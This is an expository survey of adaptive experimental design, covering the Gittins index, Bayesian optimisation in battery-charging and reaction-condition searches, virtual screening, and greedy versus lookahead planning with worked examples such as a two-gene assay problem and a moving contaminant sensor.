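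Suppose a new catalyst has a 20% chance of working. It earns $1,000 every day if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and one day's use shows which. The best rule is to drop it after a day if it fails and keep it forever if it works. After discounting, keeping it forever counts as 10 days, so the expected earnings are 0.2 × 10 × $1,000 = $2,000 and the expected discounted time is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8 days. Dividing the earnings by the time gives an index of about $714 a day. The manager should therefore try the new catalyst in place of a reliable one that earns up to about $714 a day, although he expects only $200 on the first day.

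Treating each option separately saves computation. If each of ten options can have 20 different records of success and failure, there are about 10 trillion combinations of records, but an index table needs only 20 entries, provided the options are of the same type. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) notes that one table serves a trial with any number of treatments. Calculating the table for a horizon of 750 patients takes about 280,000 steps. Whoever calculates the table has to think ahead, but a program that only looks up the scores gets the best long-run result without comparing sequences of experiments.

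The result depends on several assumptions:

- The options are independent, so that testing one reveals nothing about the others. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) relaxes this to options that are independent given some shared information.
- An option does not change while nobody is using it, so a catalyst that decays on the shelf would not qualify.
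- The experimenter uses one option at a time.
- The series goes on forever, and each step is worth a fixed fraction of the one before.

The last assumption sometimes matters less in practice than in theory. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives an example with a fixed number of rounds in which a version of the index makes the wrong choice. But in its simulations with two options and few rounds, the index strategy and the optimal strategy behaved almost identically.

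Laboratory searches usually break more than one of these assumptions. They have fixed budgets, often test many samples at once, and use Gaussian processes because one result gives information about similar options. A test can then be worth doing for what it reveals about other candidates, and no single score per option captures this value exactly. Scully and Terenin report that a version of the index still performs very well in Bayesian optimisation, although it is no longer guaranteed to be the best.

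### New experiments on batteries

Fast charging shortens a battery's life. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) searched 224 schedules for charging a lithium-ion battery to 80% in ten minutes, each a different sequence of currents, to find the one that lets the battery last for the most cycles. Running one battery to failure takes about 40 days, so testing every schedule three times with equipment for 48 batteries would have taken about 560 days, while their search took 16 days.

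The researchers stopped each test after 100 cycles, or about four days, and a statistical model predicted the battery's lifetime from the data so far. A Gaussian process combined these predictions, and the program chose the 48 schedules with the highest upper bounds on lifetime for the next round. Each upper bound was the estimated lifetime plus a multiple of its uncertainty. The multiple shrank with each round, which moved the search from exploring to exploiting. After four rounds and 185 usable batteries, the program had never tried 117 of the 224 schedules, and it had used two thirds of the batteries on about a fifth of all the schedules.

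Most of the time saved came from stopping tests early, which made each one ten times shorter. Running 192 tests instead of the planned 672 made the search another 3.5 times shorter. The 16 days don't include the time needed to build the lifetime model, which Attia and colleagues trained on 41 batteries that had already run to failure.

To check the results, they ran five batteries to failure on each of nine schedules. Batteries on the program's top three schedules lasted 895 cycles on average, compared with 728 for those on four schedules based on earlier publications. The program overestimated lifetimes but ranked the nine schedules well, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The best few schedules were nearly equal, so the program had identified a good group more clearly than a single best schedule.

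Attia and colleagues then used the data from these nine schedules to simulate simpler versions of their method. Random selection without early prediction needed about 7,700 battery-hours to reach a competitive result, while the full method needed about 500. Bayesian optimisation did about as well as random selection at first and better after more testing. In other simulations, it helped most when few batteries could be tested at once.

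Surprisingly, the best schedules kept the current nearly constant. Earlier work had recommended lowering the current as the battery fills, to stop lithium metal from building up on the electrode. Attia and colleagues suspect that heat does more damage than lithium build-up in these cells. The program's search did not depend on that explanation, because its only objective was the number of cycles.

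A later experiment, described in *Feature driven closed loop optimization for battery fast charging* (2023), replaced the lifetime model with a measurement from the early cycles that is closely related to lifetime. The program searched 224 ten-minute schedules and found ones that gave long battery life with several different acquisition functions, which suggests that the choice of function mattered little in this experiment.

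### New experiments on reactions

Chemists often tune a reaction on one pair of starting materials and then find that the same conditions work badly on others. Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying general reaction conditions by bandit optimization*, treated each set of reaction conditions as an arm. Pulling an arm meant running the reaction under those conditions on one of many possible starting materials, and the reward was the yield. The best arm had the highest average yield across all the starting materials. Their program used upper confidence bounds, a rule designed to keep regret low, but they judged it by how often it identified the best conditions.

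In one experiment, chemists attached ten different anilines, a family of ring-shaped compounds, to the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin. With eight activators (reagents that make the acid group reactive), four bases and three solvents, there were 960 possible reactions. The program chose five reactions per round. Because it had to choose all five before any of their results were available, it used a second model's predictions until the real yields arrived. After eight rounds the chemists dropped the four lowest-ranked activators, and after 16 more rounds the program had used 120 reactions.

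Wang and colleagues then ran the other 840 reactions to check the program's results. It had ranked the top three activators correctly and found nine of the ten best combinations of activator and base, with the top four in the right order. The one it missed was among the most popular combinations in chemistry. The chemists had eliminated its activator, HATU, after the first eight rounds because it did poorly on average. The best combination used an activator that chemists seldom choose for this job.

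A second experiment joined phenols to another group of compounds, under 36 possible sets of conditions. After testing 90 of the 900 possible reactions, the program selected an organic base in an alcohol at 60 °C. Wang and colleagues tested this recipe on 11 pairs of starting materials that included a compound new to the program, and compared it with two recipes that had done well at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. The program's recipe had an average yield of about 19%, against about 9% and 12% for the other two, and was clearly worse on only one pair. All three averages are low. The program had found the most widely usable of the 36 recipes, but that recipe may not work well for a particular product.

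Wang and colleagues treat the arms as independent, so the program doesn't use a result with one solvent to predict how a similar solvent will perform. Chemists don't have to describe the conditions by lists of properties, but the method becomes wasteful with more than about 100 related options. They therefore still have to narrow thousands of possible conditions to a few dozen before the program starts.

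### Replays of existing data

Laboratories can rarely run the same search hundreds of times with different rules for choosing experiments. Researchers instead take a dataset of known results, hide them, and reveal each one only when the program selects that experiment. This replay allows a fair comparison of the rules, but it leaves out equipment failures and yields no new materials.

Wang and colleagues tested their bandit program by replaying three published reaction datasets 500 times each. Their main baseline tried every set of conditions equally often and then picked the best. Within 100 experiments, the program's accuracy at finding the best conditions was higher than the baseline's by up to 28% in one dataset and 31% in another. The gain was only 8% in the third, which had just four conditions and where the baseline already did well.

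Wang and colleagues also ran all 1,536 combinations of 24 ligands (molecules that tune a metal catalyst) with 64 products, then replayed the results to test the program. Any of 12 ligands could have looked best, depending on which product a chemist had used for tuning. One of them, triphenylphosphine, was best for several products but averaged only 32% over all 64, against 46% for the best ligand overall. After 200 experiments the program picked one of the five best ligands 85% of the time, compared with 71% for the baseline. When new starting materials were added partway through and the ligands' ranking changed, the program switched to testing the new top ligands.

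Drug searches can involve far more candidates. In virtual screening, a docking program simulates how a molecule fits into a protein and scores how tightly it should bind. Graff, Shakhnovich and Coley (2020), in *Accelerating High-Throughput Virtual Screening Through Molecular Pool-Based Active Learning*, replayed an earlier screen of 99.5 million molecules against a bacterial enzyme. Their program scored a random 0.4% of the library, trained a neural network on the scores, and used the network to choose five more batches of the same size. After scoring 2.4% of the library, it had found 87.9% of the 50,000 best-scoring molecules, while a random search would have found about 2.4%.

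That figure comes from the greedy rule, which picks the molecules with the highest predicted scores and ignores uncertainty. An upper confidence bound did better here, at 94.8%, but not consistently elsewhere. Thompson sampling did poorly on a library of about 10,000 molecules when the model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Graff and colleagues think the model's uncertainties were so large compared with the differences between its predictions that Thompson sampling's choices were close to random. All the exploring rules depend on a model's uncertainty estimates, which Graff and colleagues warn are often unreliable.

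The replays also show that most of the gain came from having a predictive model at all, and little from feedback between batches. On a library of 2.1 million molecules, five guided batches found 97.7% of the top 1,000. When the program instead trained once on 8,400 random molecules and then chose the other 42,000 in one go, it found 94.9%. The split between random and guided choices mattered more, since the program found only 77.4% when it started with 42,000 random molecules and made 8,400 guided choices.

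None of these molecules were tested in a laboratory. A docking score is a computer's estimate of binding, so finding the best scores with little computation helps drug discovery only to the extent that the scores predict laboratory results.

### When random choice does better

Guided search can also lose badly. Rohr, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning*, used four sets of 2,121 metal-oxide catalysts for producing oxygen from water, which is half of the process of making hydrogen fuel. They had real measurements for every catalyst, so they could replay searches with three different aims: finding any catalyst in the top 1%, finding all 21 of them, and learning to predict the activity of the rest. The program scored each candidate by

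λ · (predicted activity) + (1 − λ) · (uncertainty),

where λ = 1 is the greedy rule and λ = 0 is pure exploration.

Guidance helped most when the goal was to find all the top catalysts, often by a factor of three to ten. The largest gain in any setting was about twentyfold. Guidance helped less when the goal was to find just one, because a random search already has a 50% chance of finding one of the 21 within about 70 tests, and the models needed 10 to 100 results before they became useful. In one set, a random forest still reached a 50% chance about three times as fast as random search.

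When the aim was to learn to predict activity, giving any weight to predicted activity that Rohr and colleagues tried made the program worse than random choice at every budget, because a program that keeps returning to good catalysts learns little about the others. Pure exploration, which tests the most uncertain candidates, was usually about as good as random choice and overtook it only after 300 to more than 1,000 tests, depending on the set of catalysts. It was also a bad way to find top catalysts, because the most uncertain candidates are often poor ones. In the worst mismatches between the selection rule and the aim, the guided program needed more than 20 times as many tests as random choice.

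Rohr and colleagues never found the greedy rule to be the best, which seems to conflict with the virtual screening results. One likely reason is that their program began with two random catalysts and chose one at a time, while Graff and colleagues began with thousands of random molecules, so their model had learned from a broad sample before it started to exploit.

The twentyfold gain is over random selection. No chemist picks catalysts at random, so the gain over an expert's choices could be smaller. Rohr and colleagues also point out that robots had printed all the samples together in advance. Guidance would therefore have shortened only the measurements, and the saving over the whole project would have been less than twentyfold.

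### Where Bayesian optimisation struggles

A Gaussian process works best with a few settings and a smooth response. With the standard training method, computation grows with the cube of the number of results, so ten times the data takes a thousand times the computation. Graff and colleagues therefore used other models for their largest libraries. Predictions also get worse with more settings. With three temperatures to set, a few dozen results may cover the range reasonably well, but with 30 settings almost every candidate is far from anything the program has tried, and the model's predictions revert to its starting assumptions.

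Sahinidis (2026), in *Data-driven optimization*, argues that these weaknesses matter in laboratories, where searches can involve dozens of settings, choices between distinct materials, strict physical limits and noisy measurements. In a comparison of 42 optimisation programs on 502 test problems, Bayesian optimisation solved about 9% within 2,500 evaluations, while a new program, branch-and-model, solved 81%. Sahinidis favours methods like this, which divide the space of possible settings into regions and concentrate on the promising ones.

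The gap is large, but it comes from a one-page conference abstract that does not define what counts as solving a problem or name the Bayesian programs. The test problems had between one and 300 settings, and the evaluations were computer calculations. Even the best program failed on about a fifth of the problems, and a team of eight complementary programs raised the share solved to 88%. Attia and colleagues searched over three free settings with fewer than 200 batteries, so the 9% figure is weak evidence of how well Bayesian optimisation does in a search like theirs. Sahinidis also describes a laboratory search for better perovskite solar cells, in which a different kind of optimiser adjusted six settings across three layers of the cell, but the abstract gives no efficiency figures and no comparison with a Bayesian search.

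## When is it not enough to pick the best next experiment?

Expected information gain and most acquisition functions score an experiment by how useful its own result is likely to be. A program that always runs the experiment with the top score is greedy, or myopic, because it chooses each one as if it were the last. But an experiment can change how useful later ones are, which is why Rainforth and colleagues call the standard adaptive method "subtly sub-optimal".

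### Planning over belief states

To take later experiments into account, a program can treat its posterior as the state of a decision problem. Each result moves it from one belief state to another. Let b be the current belief state and n the number of experiments left. When none are left, a utility U scores the final belief, for example by the probability that the program's best guess is right. The value of a belief is then

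V₀(b) = U(b),

Vₙ(b) = max over ξ of [ average over y of Vₙ₋₁(b′) ],

where b′ is the posterior after design ξ has given result y. The program works backwards. It finds the best last experiment for every belief it might hold by then, uses those values to find the best experiment before it, and so on back to the present. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives the next experiment for every possible history of results.

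Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, show that two common ways of designing experiments are restricted versions of this problem. A greedy program uses the results so far to choose each experiment, but ignores how that choice affects later ones. A batch design plans all the experiments together in advance and can't respond to their results. The best policy looks ahead and adapts, so if the model is right, its expected utility is at least as high as that of either.

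Planning ahead is difficult because there are so many possible futures. Ten designs with two outcomes each give 20 branches at every step, which makes 3.2 million paths over five steps and about 10 trillion over ten. Some paths lead to the same belief, and if the order of the results doesn't matter, the 3.2 million paths end in at most 42,504 different beliefs. A greedy program still does far less computation, with 20 trial updates per step, or 100 over five steps. When results are continuous measurements, there are infinitely many branches, so planners have to approximate.

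### Two genes and an assay

A biologist wants to know whether an organism has trait X, which appears when exactly one of two genes is active. Each gene is active with probability 1/2, independently of the other. She can test either gene without error, or run a direct assay for X that is right 75% of the time, with independent errors on each run. She can run two experiments in total.

X starts with a probability of 1/2. If she reads the first gene and finds it active, X then depends on whether the second is inactive, which also has a probability of 1/2. Reading one gene therefore yields zero bits about X, whatever the result. The assay yields 0.19 bits, so a greedy program chooses it. Reading a single gene would still yield nothing as the second experiment, so the program repeats the assay.

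| Plan | First gain | Second gain | Total | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assay twice | 0.19 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.33 bits | 75% |
| Assay, then one gene | 0.19 bits | 0 bits | 0.19 bits | 75% |
| Both genes | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

The second assay doesn't improve her chance of being right. If the two results agree, she is 90% sure, and if they disagree, she is back at 50%, which averages out to the same 75%. The greedy program never reads the genes, however many assays it runs, because reading a single gene always scores zero and another assay always scores a little more than zero. It needs about ten assays on average to reach more than 99% certainty about what two gene readings would have settled.

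A program that looks two steps ahead reads both genes. Like the greedy program, it aims to be as certain as possible about X. The only difference is that it compares pairs of experiments instead of single ones. Here it could request both readings in advance, without waiting for the first result.

The planner does depend more heavily on the model. Suppose X actually appears when one or both genes are active. After reading both genes, the program assigns its answer a probability of 1, but the answer is wrong whenever both are active, which is one time in four. Repeated assays would eventually give the right answer, because they don't rely on the rule connecting the genes to the trait.

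Looking two steps ahead isn't always enough. If X appeared when an odd number of three genes was active, any two readings would yield zero bits, and a program would have to look three steps ahead. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, use a more extreme example, in which groups of items jointly encode the location of a treasure. They prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best possible value on all problems of this general kind, where n is the number of items to choose from. Lookahead therefore helps most when somebody already knows something about how the experiments work together.

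### Diminishing returns

The two genes are worth more together than separately. Greedy choice has a guarantee in the opposite case, called submodularity, where doing other experiments first never increases what an experiment adds.

Suppose the best set of k experiments has a total value of 1. At any stage, adding that whole set would close the gap between the value so far and 1. With diminishing returns, at least one experiment in the set would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice is at least as good as that experiment. After k greedy choices, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)^k, which is 25% for two experiments, 33% for five, and never more than 1/e, or about 37%. Greedy choice thus achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. In the biologist's case, diminishing returns would have guaranteed the greedy program 0.75 bits from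 two experiments, but it got only 0.33.

In *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2012) use the same logical rule as in the two-gene example to show that information gain lacks this property in general. They also prove that it does have the property when the results are independent of one another once the target is known. The biologist's tests don't meet this condition, because if she already knows that the organism has X, she can infer from one gene being active that the other is inactive.

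The condition does hold if the biologist makes the pair of genes her target instead of X. Once the states of both genes are known, the gene readings are fully determined and the assay's errors are independent. Reading a gene now yields one bit about the pair, while the assay still yields 0.19 bits. So the greedy program reads one gene, then the other, and the biologist can work out X from the two.

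But this remedy works only if the target is broad enough without being too broad. If she doesn't know which genes matter and makes all 22 candidates the target, every reading yields one bit. Greedy selection is then a random choice among equally informative readings, and two such choices have only a 1 in 231 chance of finding the right pair.

### Guarantees for choices that depend on results

Golovin and Krause extended this argument from sets of experiments to policies, in which each choice depends on earlier results. Their condition, adaptive submodularity, is that the expected benefit of an experiment never rises as more results come in, whatever those results are. If it holds, and no experiment has a negative expected benefit, a greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the value of the best policy with the same number of experiments. It achieves at least 86% if it runs twice as many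 experiments as the best policy, and at least 95% if it runs three times as many.

The condition holds for error-free tests, such as the technician's tests on the eight machine parts, if their value is the total probability of the hypotheses they rule out. It also saves computation. Since scores can only fall, an old score is an upper limit, and a program need not recompute it for a candidate whose old score is already below the best updated score. In two sensor-selection problems, skipping these calculations made Golovin and Krause's program between about 4 and 40 times faster.

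Information gain can fail the condition even when all errors are independent. The technician who was 90% sure which circuit board was faulty had an imperfect test that was expected to give 0.1 bits of information. If the result points to the other board, she becomes less sure, and the expected information from repeating the test rises to 0.24 bits.

Greedy selection still has weaker guarantees in some settings. *BALAR* (2026), which describes a program that chooses questions to put to people, proves that greedy selection by information gain gains at least 63% as much information as the best fixed set of questions, if the answers are independent given the target. The best policy, which can adapt its questions to the answers, may do better than any fixed set. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy selection gathers nearly as much information as possible in some problems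 with persistent noise, where repeating a test gives the same error. This guarantee depends on how well the noisy results distinguish the true results from one another. If they do so too poorly, greedy selection fails to pick informative tests.

An experimenter may care less about the information from a fixed number of tests than about how many tests it takes to get an answer. Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, study yes-or-no tests whose results are fully determined by the answer. Suppose that some available test always has a probability of "yes" within δ of one half. The greedy program then needs, on average, at most

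H / h(½ + δ)

tests, where H is the initial entropy in bits and h(p) is the entropy of a result with probability p. No strategy can need fewer than H on average. Even if the best available test is as lopsided as 90 to 10, greedy choice needs at most about 2.1 times this minimum. In two collections of animal images with labelled attributes, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found values of δ of 0.22 and 0.17, which limit the excess to about 17% and 9%.

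Without well-balanced tests, greedy choice can do much worse than the best strategy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite problems Donald Loveland constructed in 1985, in which greedy choice needs at least n/16 times as many tests as the best strategy, where n is the number of possible answers. With 1,600 answers, that is at least 100 times as many. This is compatible with the 63% guarantee, because a program can quickly rule out answers that hold most of the probability and then need many more tests to eliminate the unlikely ones that remain.

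### How often does greedy choice fail?

Experiments are often worth more together than the sum of their separate values. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) shows that this happens even when the target is just a sum of independent, normally distributed quantities plus noise. With two quantities of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.1, measuring one of them yields 0.47 bits about the sum, and measuring the other afterwards yields 1.73 bits. Greedy choice still works here if no other test yields more than 0.47 bits, but it goes wrong when another test looks better by itself and leads the program away from the useful combination.

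Bingham studied a greedy rule that subtracts a penalty for cost from each test's information gain and stops when no test has a positive score. In 4,000 small problems with known exact solutions, the loss from choosing one step at a time was close to zero. This suggests that traps are rare in small problems like those. On a much larger problem, choosing tests for hospital patients, the loss was too hard to compute. The same rule would fail completely if the biologist had no assay, because each gene would score zero minus its cost and the program would stop before reading either.

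*Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (Fujii and Sakaue, 2019) defines a ratio that measures how far an adaptive problem is from diminishing returns, and uses it to extend the greedy guarantee to a wider class of problems. In the simpler case of equally expensive tests chosen in advance, γ is the worst-case ratio of the sum of the tests' separate gains to their joint gain, and greedy choice achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value. This is the usual 63% when γ = 1 and 39% when γ = ½. For the two genes, the separate gains add up to zero, so γ is zero and the guarantee falls to 0%.

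### Changing the score or the list of experiments

A greedy program can sometimes do well with a different score. In *Near–Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray show that a greedy version of repeated halving can do very badly when tests are noisy, and propose a score based on pairs of hypotheses. The two genes have four possible combinations, and four pairs of these combinations disagree about X. A pair is eliminated when either of its combinations is ruled out. Reading one gene rules out two combinations and eliminates three of the pairs, and reading the other gene eliminates the last pair. An experiment's score is the expected weight of the pairs it eliminates, where a pair's weight is the product of its two combinations' probabilities. The first gene read is worth more than the second, so this score has diminishing returns where information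 gain had none. *ReCAP* (2026) proves this property directly for tests that lead to a diagnosis.

This doesn't fully solve the biologist's problem. If the program treats the assay's errors as extra hypotheses, the assay removes 81% of the total weight and a gene removes 75%, so the program again chooses the assay first. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) develops another score for tests that, like the gene readings, depend on the target only indirectly. If all tests have two outcomes and independent errors, the number of tests the greedy policy needs is provably close to the number needed by the best policy that meets a stricter limit on prediction error.

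A simpler solution is to change the list of experiments. Suppose the biologist adds "read both genes" as a single design that takes two runs. It yields half a bit per run, compared with 0.19 for the assay, so a greedy program that ranks designs by information per run will choose it. Chen and colleagues report that self-driving laboratories often handle long procedures in a similar way, with people specifying the structure of the procedure and the program adjusting its settings. The program then needs less lookahead because people have done part of the planning, but it can only use combinations they thought to include.

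### Where research calls for lookahead

In many self-driving laboratories, each run is a separate, expensive query with one result, and Chen and colleagues consider one-step methods well suited to such work. They recommend planning when a procedure has several dependent stages, or when its effects are delayed or irreversible. Golovin and Krause's guarantee also assumes that choosing one experiment doesn't change the state of the others. Shen and Huan cover cases where it does by adding a physical state to the belief state. The physical state can record, for example, how much of a sample is left or how hot a furnace is.

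Long set-up times are a common reason to plan several experiments ahead. Suppose each run takes an hour, but the furnace takes 24 hours to reach a new temperature. Another run at the present temperature would yield 0.05 bits of information, while each of the first ten runs at the new one would yield 0.5 bits. A program that ranks single runs by information per hour would stay at the present temperature, because it counts the whole wait against the first new run, which scores only 0.02 bits per hour. Ten runs at the new temperature would yield five bits in 34 hours, or about 0.15 bits per hour.

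Choosing tests by a similar ratio, information per dollar, can fail when the budget is fixed. If the biologist has $100, a $1 test worth 0.02 bits looks twice as good per dollar as a $100 test worth one bit, but buying it leaves only $99, too little for the better test. Krause and Guestrin avoid this by trying every set of three starting tests and completing each set greedily. With diminishing returns, this restores the 63% guarantee for sets chosen in advance, but the computation grows with the fifth power of the number of tests instead of the square.

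A multi-stage synthesis yields product only at the end, so if each step is scored by its immediate yield, every step before the last scores zero. Suppose a synthesis takes five days and 60% of batches fail on the first day. A chemist who always finishes the procedure gets one good batch every 12.5 days on average. If a quick check on the first day reveals the failures, she can abandon those batches and get a good one every 6.5 days. The check makes no product and is useful only because it helps her decide whether to continue.

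Some experiments use up the sample. Suppose scanning a rare crystal yields 0.3 bits about its structure and leaves it intact, while dissolving it yields 0.5 bits. A greedy program dissolves the crystal and has nothing left to scan. A planner scans it first and then dissolves it, for a total of 0.8 bits if the two results don't overlap. Irreversible processing also limits later choices. Chen and colleagues point out that a soft material's properties can depend on the order and timing of the steps as well as on the recipe, so a chemist who cures a gel too early may lose options that later steps can't restore.

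Lookahead matters most when researchers must first build the instrument they need. Suppose the biologist can't read genes at all, but can use two of her next five experimental slots to build an assay that is right 99% of the time. Building it reveals nothing about X, so a greedy program scores it zero and runs the old assay five times. The program's answer is then right 90% of the time, while a single run of the new assay would be right 99% of the time. With only two slots left, she should use the old assay, because building the new one would leave no slot to run it.

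## How are multi-step experimental plans computed, and how much do they gain?

The biologist with two genes and two runs can solve the planning equation by hand, but a program that handles continuous measurements can only approximate the solution. It can learn to estimate the value of each belief, or learn a policy that chooses the next experiment directly from past results. In simulations, such plans often beat greedy choice, but part of the gain comes from faster or more accurate computation rather than lookahead.

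### Learning what a belief is worth

Approximate dynamic programming works backwards from the last experiment, as the planning equation does. A program samples some of the beliefs it might hold before the last experiment, calculates the value of the best experiment for each, and fits a function that predicts this value for other beliefs. It then uses that function to value beliefs one experiment earlier, and repeats the process back to the first experiment. Huan and Marzouk applied this approach to Bayesian experimental design in 2016. Their program still has a lot to compute in the laboratory. The fitted function gives the value of a belief but not which experiment to run, so before each run the program has to search through possible designs and simulate the results of each.

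Shen and Huan avoid that search by training two neural networks together. The policy network takes the list of designs and results so far and returns the next design. The critic network predicts the total reward from using a given design now and following the policy afterwards. In each round of training, the program simulates about 1,000 campaigns (complete series of experiments), making small random changes to the policy's designs to test alternatives. It fits the critic to the rewards from these campaigns, then adjusts the policy in the direction the critic predicts will raise the reward. This approach is called policy gradient.

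Shen and Huan also prove that the expected information from a campaign is the same whether the program adds up the gains from each experiment or compares the first prior with the final posterior. The program can therefore skip the intermediate posteriors and do a single Bayesian update at the end of each simulated campaign.

On a problem with two experiments and a known best score of 0.783, policy gradient and approximate dynamic programming both scored 0.775, with a standard error of 0.006. Policy gradient improved only the computing time. It trained in 24 seconds instead of 837, and then chose each design in 0.2 milliseconds instead of about 1.2 seconds.

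### Training on whole campaigns

Deep Adaptive Design, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a policy network without a critic. Two recent extensions describe the procedure: Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, apply it to systems that change over time, and Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, apply it to finding which of many factors affect a result. The steps are:

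1. Draw a "true" value θ₀ of the unknown from the prior, and let the network run a whole campaign on a simulator, choosing each design from the simulated results so far.
2. Draw L decoy values from the same prior, and calculate how probable the complete history of designs and results would have been under each.
3. Score the campaign by how much better the true value explains the history than a typical value does.
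4. Adjust the network to raise the average score, and repeat with new simulated campaigns.
5. In the laboratory, give the trained network the real history. It returns the next design without computing a posterior or searching.

If h is the complete history, the score in step 3 is

log [ p(h | θ₀) / average of p(h | θ₀), p(h | θ₁), …, p(h | θ_L) ].

This is the contrastive bound for a single experiment, applied to a whole campaign. Its average approaches the total expected information gain from below as the number of decoys grows.

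The biologist's two genes show why training on this score produces lookahead. Suppose a policy reads both genes and finds that only the first is active. The probability of that history is 1/2 if the organism has trait X, and 1/4 on average over all four combinations of genes. The ratio is 2, so with enough decoys the history scores log₂ 2, or one bit, as does every other history in which the policy reads both genes. A policy that runs the assay twice averages 0.33 bits. Training therefore favours reading both genes, even though the first reading gives no information about the trait by itself.

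In that example the biologist cares about X, not the genes. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu extended the score to such cases by averaging the top of the fraction over the unknowns that don't matter. They used it in a simulated experiment on drug absorption, where patients also differ in how fast they clear the drug. The trained policy begins every campaign with the same infusion, then gives the next dose earlier to simulated patients who clear the drug quickly. Estimating clearance was not part of its objective, but the best time to measure absorption depends on clearance.

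Another of their policies was trained to find out whether a high nutrient concentration slows microbial growth in a bioreactor. It learned to start with a pulse of feed that raises the concentration to a level where any slowing would show. If growth stays fast, the policy resumes feeding early to keep the concentration from falling back to an uninformative level. If growth slows, it waits before feeding again.

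The bound's ceiling of log₂(L + 1) bits now applies to the whole campaign, so long campaigns need many decoys. Herman and colleagues used 512 decoys in a task with 15 factors, each with a 20% chance of mattering. The ceiling was then 9.0 bits, but the initial uncertainty about which factors mattered was 10.8 bits, so the bound would have understated the information gained by a policy that resolved all of it.

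Training also requires calculating how a small change in the network would change the score. This is straightforward if the design is a continuous quantity, such as a feed rate, and the program can differentiate the simulator's equations. If each factor can only be high or low, a small change in the network usually doesn't change the design or its score. Herman and colleagues get round this by treating the settings as continuous when they calculate how to adjust the network. The method was unstable until they added a penalty on extreme outputs. Without it, the network produced nearly the same design for every run, and its accuracy fell by 75%.

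Reinforcement learning is another way around the problem. The program treats the simulator as a black box, tries different designs, and becomes more likely to choose a design if it led to more reward than expected. Blau and colleagues trained design policies this way in 2022, for both discrete and continuous designs. The rewards can also include penalties. Asano's bachelor's thesis, *Sequential Bayesian experimental designs via reinforcement learning* (2022), gives the example of an experimenter who wants to locate a source of sound with a moving sensor without travelling far.

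### A sensor that moves before the leak begins

Shen and Huan measured the value of lookahead with a simulated vehicle that carries a sensor around a square area to locate the source of a contaminant. They compared three policies trained with the same kind of network. The planned policy was rewarded for the whole campaign and the greedy policy only for the next measurement, while the fixed policy chose its whole route without seeing any results. Using the same kind of network makes it more likely that differences in the scores come from lookahead and feedback rather than from the quality of the approximation.

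| Simulated task | Measurements | Planned | Greedy | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak begins after the first measurement | 2 | 0.615 ± 0.007 | 0.552 ± 0.005 | not tested |
| Wind grows stronger | 2 | 1.344 ± 0.008 | 1.178 ± 0.010 | 1.264 ± 0.007 |
| Wind, with four unknowns | 4 | 3.435 ± 0.016 | 3.057 ± 0.015 | 2.856 ± 0.012 |

The scores are in nats, a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits. Scores for the first and third tasks include a penalty for moving. The margins are standard errors over 10,000 simulated campaigns.

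In the first task, there is nothing to detect when the vehicle takes its first measurement. The greedy policy stays in the centre because moving is penalised and would reveal nothing yet. The planned policy moves towards a corner, where the second measurement will be most informative. Shen and Huan set up this task to show the effect of lookahead, so its 11% gain does not indicate how much lookahead would help in an ordinary experiment.

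The planned policy also beat the greedy one by 14% in the second task and 12% in the third. In the second, even the fixed policy beat the greedy one, because it immediately moved downwind to where the later measurement would be more informative. In the third, which had four measurements and more unknowns, responding to results mattered more, and the greedy policy beat the fixed one.

Results vary widely between campaigns. In the first task, a standard error of 0.007 over 10,000 campaigns implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 nats, more than ten times the average gain from planning. A laboratory that runs only one campaign could therefore easily do better with the greedy policy, as happened in one simulated campaign that Shen and Huan show.

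### Lookahead or better computation?

Other comparisons are harder to interpret because the greedy program is worse in more than one way. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu simulated experiments that set an electric motor's voltage ten times in a tenth of a second to learn two of the motor's properties. Their trained policy gained 2.96 nats of information and a greedy program gained 2.56, each with a standard error of 0.06 over 500 simulations. The policy's errors in estimating the two properties were about 40% smaller. But besides not looking ahead, the greedy program treated its best guess about the motor as certain and chose voltages from a grid, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from looking ahead and how much from a better treatment of uncertainty.

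Speed mattered in this task because the motor needed a new voltage every 10 milliseconds. The trained policy took 24 microseconds per choice. The greedy program took 7.4 milliseconds on average but about 13 by the end, so it would have been too slow for a real motor. In a laboratory where each run takes a day, saving a few milliseconds would make no difference.

Some of the gains from multi-step plans come from responding to results, which a greedy program also does. In a simulated bioreactor with 14 hourly feed rates to choose, a trained policy's estimates had errors about 30% smaller than those from the best fixed schedule. The study did not compare the policy with a greedy program, so it doesn't show how much of this gain came from planning ahead. In ten of 5,000 simulations, misleading early readings caused the policy to stop feeding altogether, and its estimates were poor. Strouwen and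 Micluṭa-Câmpeanu attribute these failures to too little training.

The same task shows how much the quality of the optimisation can matter. A fixed schedule trained on the contrastive score reached 3.34 nats, while one based on an older criterion reached 3.45, even though the comparison used the contrastive score. The trained policy reached 3.68, so about a third of its lead over the first schedule could have come from a better fixed schedule, without feedback or lookahead. In the drug absorption task, removing the network's information about the order of past results lowered the score by 0.35 nats, nearly as much as the gap between the trained and greedy programs for the motor.

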